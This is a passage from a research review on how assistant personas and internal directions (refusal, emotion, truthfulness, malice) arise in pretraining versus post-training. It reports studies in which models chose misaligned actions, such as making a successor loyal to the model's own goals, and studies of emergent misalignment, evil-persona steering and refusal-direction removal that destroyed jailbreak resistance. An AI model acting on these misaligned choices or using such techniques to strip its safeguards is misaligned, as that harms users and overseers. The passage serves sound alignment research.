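3. A judge sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play in which the model still says it is an AI, and none. Roles with at least ten answers in one of the first two groups received a vector, the average activation over those answers.
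4. The model also answered the questions as itself, either with no system prompt or with a prompt such as "Respond as yourself".
5. The Assistant Axis is the average activation on these ordinary answers minus the average of all the full role-play vectors.

Principal component analysis of the role vectors gave a similar result without using the ordinary answers. In each model, the first principal component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the ordinary assistant is near the consultant end. In the middle layer, the cosine between this component and the Assistant Axis is above 0.71 in all three models.

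This agreement matters because the axis, as defined, could measure only whether the model is role-playing. The ordinary answers come from the assistant, but they are also the only ones that aren't role-play. The principal component separates consultants from ghosts, and the model was asked to play both. But that analysis also includes vectors from partial role-play, so some of the difference may still reflect how fully the model took on its role.

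Pushing the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to claim another identity. For example, Qwen, prompted to be an economist, answered that it was born in São Paulo when asked where it came from. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

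Lu and colleagues ran two tests of whether the axis comes from pretraining. In the first, they gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the post-trained version had written and repeated the analysis on the base version's activations. They found nearly identical principal components in the two versions and concluded that the model probably inherited these differences between characters from pretraining.

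The result is good evidence that the base model can tell these characters apart when it reads them, but weaker evidence about the characters it would write, because the post-trained model wrote all the text. Both models also read the same text, so some of the agreement comes from the text itself. If ghosts and consultants use very different words, almost any language model will place their answers far apart. Researchers could estimate how much of the agreement comes from the text by running the same answers through an unrelated base model or an untrained network. A stricter test would use characters from novels and interviews, which no assistant wrote.

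In the second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. The base models completed sentences that began with phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions for each opening and steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the completions into categories.

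Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

The base models wrote the text in this test, which avoids the main problem with the first test. The results show that these models already respond to the axis in a way that makes sense for an assistant. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and acquired other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

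The part about human characters has direct support, but the claim about AI identity depends more on what was missing from the completions. An opening such as "My job is to" suggests a person describing their work, so few completions would be about software, regardless of what the base model knew about it. Openings from a story about a computer or an interview with a chatbot would show whether steering also makes the speaker more likely to be an AI.

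Neither test shows when the axis forms during pretraining, because both used only finished base models. Researchers could repeat the second test on OLMo 3's checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They would take the axis from the OLMo 3 assistant, so early checkpoints would not need to be able to play 275 roles.

### Emotions before and after post-training

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial assistant, also has emotion vectors. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted them for 171 emotion words. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that vary a lot in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of subject matter and style.

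These vectors affect the assistant's stated preferences. The researchers had the assistant choose between pairs of activities and computed an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average, and adding "blissful" raised it by 212. The assistant therefore uses these directions when it answers as itself, not only when it writes characters.

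Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the vectors to pretraining, using the same argument from next-word prediction that applies to traits. However, extracting vectors from a finished assistant can't show when they formed.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026, preprint) compares base and post-trained versions of models from six families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, Jeong averaged the activations on short passages about each of 21 emotions, including neutral, and measured how similar the emotions were in each of the 210 possible pairs. The two versions agree if the same pairs are close together in both, even if post-training has rotated all the directions together.

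In five families, the rank correlation between the base and post-trained versions was at least 0.92, and in Mistral 7B it was 0.985. This suggests that post-training leaves the relations between emotions nearly unchanged. But correlations between separately trained models were also high, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92, with the highest between two Llama models of different sizes and generations. By this measure, the least similar base and post-trained pair is no more alike than those two Llama models. Much of the shared pattern may come from how people write about emotions, which any model would learn.

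van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found further evidence that the pattern is general. In Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the main difference among emotion vectors follows how pleasant people find the emotions, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. The figure for Claude was 0.81. All three are post-trained, so the agreement doesn't show which stage produced the pattern.

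The sixth family in Jeong's study is an apparent exception. The base version of Gemma 3 1B has a very different emotion pattern from its post-trained version, and Jeong suggests that post-training reorganizes only representations that pretraining has left immature. The evidence for this is weak because almost all of the base model's activations point the same way, which Jeong warns makes similarity scores unreliable. With only one model of this kind, it isn't clear whether post-training changed the representation or only made it measurable.

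Jeong's results also depend on whether the model reads or writes the text. In the post-trained Mistral 7B, the pattern from passages the model read correlated at only 0.09 with the pattern from text it wrote, compared with 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Numerical precision and other settings also differed in some of these comparisons, so the difference between the patterns isn't entirely due to reading and writing. This difference may still help explain why base and post-trained models look so similar in studies where both read the same text, while persona vectors, which come from text the base model wrote, transfer less well.

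### Facts and truthfulness

Post-training seems to change truthfulness less than refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared truthfulness, refusal and the representation of facts in base and post-trained models. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each with an SFT-only version and a fully post-trained version.

To find where a model stores a fact, researchers gave the model a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "Seattle is in France". They then copied the activation for one token at one layer from the first run into the second and checked whether this made the model more likely to call the false statement true. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens and layers where copying had an effect were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

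Du and colleagues also copied activations between the models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but post-training has added something the base model can't use.

Subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones gave a truthfulness direction that was highly similar in the base and post-trained models. The base model's direction could also change whether the post-trained model judged statements to be true. This is a clear case of inheritance, but it concerns whether a statement is true, not whether the speaker is honest. A model needs to recognize false statements to write either a convincing liar or an honest adviser.

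### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal is closer to character, because assistants refuse requests and most writers in a pretraining corpus don't. Du and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The direction differed between base and post-trained models. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had limited effect in the post-trained model.

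Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found a similar backward transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. A direction from the chat model could make the base model refuse, and removing that direction could stop it from refusing. They also found that base models already refuse some harmful requests. The base models they tested refused 48% of them overall, compared with 90% for the chat models. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

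A direction could transfer from the post-trained model back to the base model but not the other way. Suppose the first number in the residual stream is higher when a request's subject is harmful, and raising the second makes the model refuse. In the base model, the difference between harmful and harmless requests is (4, 1, 0), which is mostly a difference in subject. Post-training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and the difference becomes (4, 6, 0).

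The cosine between these directions is 0.74. A push of length 1 along the assistant's direction adds 0.83 to the number that leads to refusal, while the same push along the base direction adds 0.24. Both models connect this number to refusal in the same way, so the assistant's direction is more than three times as effective at causing refusals in either model. Post-training has changed which requests lead to refusal, but the assistant still refuses through the mechanism it inherited from the base model.

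This would reconcile the two studies, and it fits evidence cited by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It may not hold for every model. Kissane and colleagues found contrary evidence in LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four distinct directions each produce refusals in a different style, so a model could inherit one style from the base model and learn another in post-training.

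LLaMA 1 is important because more recent base models may have learned to refuse from other assistants. Their pretraining data can include ChatGPT conversations that people posted online. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* also pointed out that developers did not pretrain Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 on unfiltered web text. A direction in these base models still comes from pretraining, but part of it may reflect another company's earlier post-training rather than the way people write.

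In the same discussion, one participant gave a base model a system prompt that introduced a conversation with a helpful AI assistant. The model refused 100% of the harmful requests, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Another participant suggested that the model would predict fewer scruples for a "henchman" than for an "assistant". The refusal result fits the persona selection model more closely than the transfer tests do, because describing a character was enough to produce one of its typical habits.

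### Inherited ingredients and an inherited character

Base models contain many of the ingredients of an assistant. They represent facts, truth, emotions and traits in ways that post-training largely preserves, and at least some base models can refuse requests. This doesn't establish whether they also contain the assistant's character, which is a particular combination of traits and a set of habits about when to show them.

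Models with similar emotion patterns or persona components can have quite different characters. Jeong compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, which have opposite profiles on a test of compliance. Qwen gives way easily on what it claims to know but follows procedures inconsistently, and Llama does the reverse. Yet their emotion patterns correlate at 0.81. The three assistants that Lu and colleagues studied also differ in character, although their main persona components are very similar. The traits closest to the default assistant include calm and methodical for Gemma, educational and earnest for Qwen, and diplomatic and supportive for Llama.

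The best evidence that post-training inherits more than single traits comes from steering base models with the Assistant Axis. Adding this one direction made the speakers kinder and more likely to have a supportive profession, so the base model may already represent these traits as parts of one kind of person. But the axis was taken from a post-trained model, and post-training could have combined several unrelated directions into it. Adding such an axis to the base model would shift all of those traits at once and produce much the same result.

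Researchers could distinguish these explanations by extracting a direction for one of the assistant's traits, such as patience, from a base model's activations on human-written text, then steering the same model with it. If the speakers in the steered model's text also became more careful and honest, the base model would already connect these traits. If they became only more patient, the combination would more likely come from post-training. The traits in the OLMo 3 transfer test are poorly suited to this experiment because three of the four are faults that assistant training is meant to remove.

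## Experiments that change the training data

Comparing checkpoints can show when a direction forms, but not which text produced it or whether the same text would have had the same effect later in training. To answer those questions, researchers have to change the data and train the model again. The experiments so far use models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and most measure only how the models behave.

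### Toxic text and the toxicity direction

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* provides the most direct evidence about internal directions. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25% of the data. Each run used 20 to 26 billion tokens, and they trained every mixture twice with different seeds.

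The researchers expected that adding toxic text to the training data would make the toxicity direction overlap less with other concepts' directions. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They defined a direction's entanglement as its highest absolute cosine similarity with any other concept's direction. In a toy transformer with four dimensions and 12 kinds of sequence, the rarest kinds had the most entangled directions, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of them. If toxic text is rare, the toxicity direction may overlap with directions for unrelated concepts, and steering along it would disturb those too.

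In the OLMo models, training on 25% 4chan data raised the average accuracy of toxicity probes by only about one percentage point, but more attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) reached high accuracy. The number of accurate heads matters because the researchers steered by shifting the activations of only the 30 best heads. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is an automatic score from 0 to 100, and the loss is for ordinary web text.

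| Steering away from toxicity | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it is less than half as toxic (8.2 at a loss of 2.85, against 19.8 at a loss of 2.88 for the clean model). Strong steering damages the 4chan model more, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar losses. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the toxicity of the steered models rose again.

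The 4chan model scored lower than the clean model after both kinds of ordinary post-training, but the gap was much larger after DPO (27.5 versus 38.9) than after supervised fine-tuning (37.6 versus 39.3).

The experiment shows that training data can change how separable a direction is, though it's less clear that toxicity itself caused the change. The 4chan models trained on more text in total, and no run replaced 4chan with equally informal but harmless posts. The researchers also varied the amount of toxic text but not when it appeared in training, so the results don't show whether early examples matter more than late ones. The results might help explain why malice vectors barely transfer to Apertus-Instruct, since its developers filtered toxic text out of the corpus, but Apertus differs from OLMo 3 in many other ways.

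### Stories about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the material about AI in models' training data. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens. The baseline used unfiltered data. For the second model, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human intelligences negatively, about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). These documents included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

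The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote two sets of these scenarios from texts on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only the first set.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
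|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive stories have a large effect, which extends to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that negative stories make a model worse is much weaker. A model guessing between two options gets 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had no consistent preference. The improvement from removing ordinary discussion of AI is stronger evidence that such discussion does harm.

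All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When a system prompt also asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with positive stories did so 9% of the time. The model trained with negative stories also ended up less misaligned than the baseline, much as the 4chan models became easier to detoxify. Tice and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

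The researchers measured only behaviour, so the stories could have changed either the malice direction itself or where the model places AI assistants along it. The second seems more likely, because a model learns about malice from far more text than the 1% the researchers added. To check, they could extract a malice vector from each base model and see whether a prompt about an AI assistant gives a reading closer to that model's malicious or kind average. This would avoid comparing the vectors' coordinates across separate runs.

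### A character planted from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model a particular assistant character during pretraining. They wrote a constitution of values and had a language model comment on pretraining documents in the first person, as someone who holds those values. The comments average 53 tokens and cite articles of the constitution. They appear at random points in about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half harmless, and make up 0.55% of the training tokens.

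Each comment follows a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Post-training later uses the same marker, which the model has already associated with the planted character. The team uses the term "binding" for the connection between that character and the finished assistant persona.

The main models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained without comments, one with comments throughout pretraining, one with comments only in midtraining, and one with comments in both. Another was trained with the loss on harmful documents removed. All received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, rewritten to fit the planted character.

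The models with comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution more closely and did better on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the fine-tuning had targeted. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The models with comments throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. Because models of this size often hedge or refuse, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options rather than the models' written answers.

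These gains depended on the later training. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers in the conversation data instead of the rewritten ones, the improvement on dilemmas largely disappeared. This result would fit the persona selection model if post-training had selected another character. But it would also occur if the rewritten answers only cued a style of reasoning the model had already learned.

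In another test, the researchers removed from the fine-tuning data every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with comments throughout still cited that article 21% as often as it did after fine-tuning on the full data. The model without comments never cited it, but nothing in its training data mentioned the article. The result shows that something from pretraining carried over into the assistant, which could be knowledge of the constitution's text or commitment to its values.

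These experiments examined only one internal direction, the one for refusal. Removing it from the activations destroyed resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The models trained with comments lost the most resistance, but those that had received comments throughout pretraining kept their lead on values. Refusal and the choice of values therefore seem partly separate, though no one extracted a direction for values.

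### The evidence for acting early or late

The two studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues report that adding positive stories only during midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit. Minder and colleagues found that adding comments only during midtraining didn't help their 3-billion-parameter models with moral dilemmas. The model with comments throughout chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the one without comments, and 19 points less often than the one with comments only in midtraining.

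The type of test may explain the difference. The stories show an AI choosing well in situations much like those in the test questions, and even the questions they didn't cover concern the same kinds of risk. Late training may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in such cases, while changing its priorities in less familiar situations may require examples spread over more of training. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which fits this explanation. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in post-training.

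The comparison between early and late comments also may not isolate the effect of timing. The researchers matched the training text carefully, but the late model saw each document twice, first as ordinary text and again in midtraining, when it learned only from the comment. It never learned to predict a document and its comment together, and this separation may explain part of its disadvantage. In a smaller experiment, keeping the comments but removing the loss on harmful documents eliminated nearly all of the model's advantage in following the constitution. The two cases differ, however, because the late model did learn to predict those documents earlier.

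The comments continued throughout pretraining, so including them "from token zero" does not show that the earliest data mattered most. Only about 2.5% of them would fall within the first 12.6 billion tokens, by which point the first persona vectors worked in OLMo 3. Starting the comments after that point might have worked just as well. To test when the comments matter most, researchers would need to compare runs with the same number of comments placed only in the first tenth of training, only in the middle or only at the end.

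The case for acting early rests on the results for values and how well they last. After further training on chemistry questions, all the models did worse on values, but those trained with comments throughout kept their lead. On dilemmas, their advantage over models trained with late comments was also larger with 3 billion parameters than with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, where it was only 4 points. Minder and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which Sam and colleagues found that earlier safety interventions produced more robust models.

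Changing the data late in training takes much less compute. Each of the runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 hours, while a developer can repeat midtraining on an existing base model. Early comments don't seem to help models resist jailbreaks. Resistance fell sharply in every model after the chemistry training, and mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored it.

The experiments by Minder and colleagues are too limited to support their strong claim that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. They used one stage of supervised fine-tuning, whereas commercial assistants also go through preference training and a lot of reinforcement learning. The result on values also comes from very few pretraining runs, since the model without comments and the one with late comments were the same run until midtraining.

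The early formation of a direction doesn't by itself justify intervening early. The first OLMo 3 malice vector worked on the checkpoint it came from but had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so much can change after a direction first forms. The team has published the new models' pretraining checkpoints, so other researchers could extract persona vectors from the runs with and without comments and test whether the comments change when the directions form or only where the assistant's activations fall along them.

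### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can also study inherited characters through emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues produced by training a model on insecure code. Wang and colleagues had already linked this misbehaviour to a toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open chat models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers from the same field, such as medicine. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the first copy. This comparison removes features that merely reflect a medical or legal subject.

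About a fifth of the features the researchers selected for testing could produce misalignment in a well-behaved model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models to find out what kind of text these features reflect. The documents that activated the features most strongly often involved villains, domination and manipulation, though features for sarcasm or evading rules responded to a wide range of subjects. Fine-tuning on a feature's top documents usually strengthened that feature but didn't produce coherent misalignment.

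Conversations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced the effect at rates of up to about 11%. In Gemma 3, the rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for conversations based on random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did either the conversational form or the style of the model that wrote the conversations. The researchers suggest that the conversations may attach an existing character to the assistant, which would be an unintended case of persona binding.

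This still doesn't establish that villain stories created the features. The models' real training data isn't public, so the researchers used the OLMo 3 corpus as a substitute, and a document can activate a feature without having helped to form it. They note that a direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they couldn't afford to do.

### Removing a persona subspace during fine-tuning

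*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether broad misalignment depends on directions that exist before the harmful training. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model already trained as a chat assistant.

1. The model writes an answer under a neutral system prompt.
2. It reads the same answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious.
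3. The difference in activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer, reflects who is supposed to be speaking, because the words are identical.
4. Repeating this for many pairs and keeping the four main directions gives a persona subspace for one field, such as medicine or code.

The persona subspaces for four fields had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Random subspaces are a weak baseline, as random directions are for single vectors. Subspaces that separate writing styles overlapped even more between fields, at 0.80. However, the shared persona directions had an overlap of only 0.18 with the shared style directions, so they mostly represent something other than style.

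Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the subspace from the residual stream at every pass. In the toy model from the start of the report, removing the malice direction u = (0.8, 0.6, 0) from the activation (1, 2, 2) means subtracting 2.0u, where 2.0 is the activation's reading along u. The result is (−0.6, 0.8, 2), which has a reading of zero along u.

After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the persona subspace lowered the rate to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate from 0% to 45.4% as the strength of the addition increased. The persona directions overlap with the Assistant Axis, but removing only the part orthogonal to that axis still lowered the rate to 0%.

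Timing mattered here too. Removing the subspace only after the harmful training, while the model wrote its answers, cut misalignment by about a third. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it, though the later intervention may simply have been weaker.

The intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour, cutting the rate of harmful advice in the model's training field from 90% to zero, although it didn't prevent the model from learning from harmless examples. Nadaf points out that the broad and narrow results come from the same alignment scores, so anything that makes every answer more aligned will lower both. The subspace could carry either a tendency to misbehave broadly or the ability to play any bad character, including a reckless doctor. Insecure code would allow a better test because a program can check it for security flaws without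 judging the model's character.

Another of Nadaf's experiments bears on why the effect is broad. If the model treats bad examples as evidence about the speaker, the same amount of bad data should have more effect when it covers several fields, whereas spreading the data shouldn't increase the effect if breadth is only a side effect of many small weight changes. Training on data from four fields raised the probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained models did. But the result reversed when Nadaf measured the probability of misaligned answers relative to that of aligned ones, and judged answers showed no reliable difference.

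These results all come from one model that had already been through post-training, so Nadaf leaves open whether the subspace comes from pretraining. "Pre-existing" means only that the subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning.

### How far the effect depends on the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a general evil persona is a poor explanation of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned six chat models on harmful data and asked them 822 varied questions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each question's activation was from the average activation of the harmful training prompts. Questions closer to that average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data.

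This shows that the spread of misbehaviour is partly predictable, but the figure overstates how predictable a single answer is. The researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation, and reported the result from the best layer. When the training data was advice, open-ended questions, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to lie closer to the training examples. The researchers did not find this problem with insecure code.

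The form of the examples mattered too. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. This agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that villainous content isn't enough by itself.

Their most direct challenge to a shared persona comes from the misalignment directions in the fine-tuned models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

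This conflicts less with Nadaf's results than it might seem to. Nadaf found the shared subspace by telling a model, without fine-tuning it, that the speaker was reckless or cautious, while Li and colleagues compared models after harmful training. A model could have one general representation of a reckless speaker and still change in different ways when it learns from advice and from code. The studies agree well where both compared fine-tuned models, because the three models in which Nadaf found a strongly shared direction had all learned from bad advice.

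The case for a shared persona is weakest for insecure code. In Nadaf's own runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, no more often than models trained on the same code presented as teaching material. Removing the persona subspace while training a model that does become misaligned from insecure code would be a much stronger test.

Li and colleagues also compared harmful fine-tuning with a system prompt that told the model to be evil. The prompt's effect didn't usually depend on distance from the training data, so they conclude that fine-tuning does something other than change the persona. In OLMo 3.1, however, the correlation with distance was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that a persona would appear equally in every context. The prompt is present for every question, but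 fine-tuning could strengthen an existing character mainly in situations that resemble the training examples. The effect of fine-tuning would then also depend on distance. The persona selection model allows for this because the text of a conversation can still shift the character.

### What checkpoints could add

A study of OLMo 3's checkpoints could settle the question that Nadaf leaves open. Researchers could extract the persona subspace from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, before midtraining introduces assistant-like text, and remove it while fine-tuning the finished assistant on harmful advice. If this worked as well as removing the assistant's own subspace, post-training could not have created the part of the subspace that makes removal work.

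Researchers could also apply Nadaf's method to checkpoints too early for the persona-vector recipe, using human-written answers and a third-person description of the speaker. But a failure with an early subspace would be hard to interpret. If an early direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the later one, removing it leaves 91% of the later direction's squared length, which the model could still use.

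Another experiment would avoid having to match directions between checkpoints. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same short training in conversation, fine-tune one copy on bad medical advice and another on good advice, and find the earliest checkpoint where the bad advice affects unrelated answers. If that checkpoint came soon after the malice vector first worked, a simple trait direction might be enough to spread the behaviour. If it came much later, the model would probably need to learn something more, such as that a person who gives reckless medical advice is likely to be reckless about other things.
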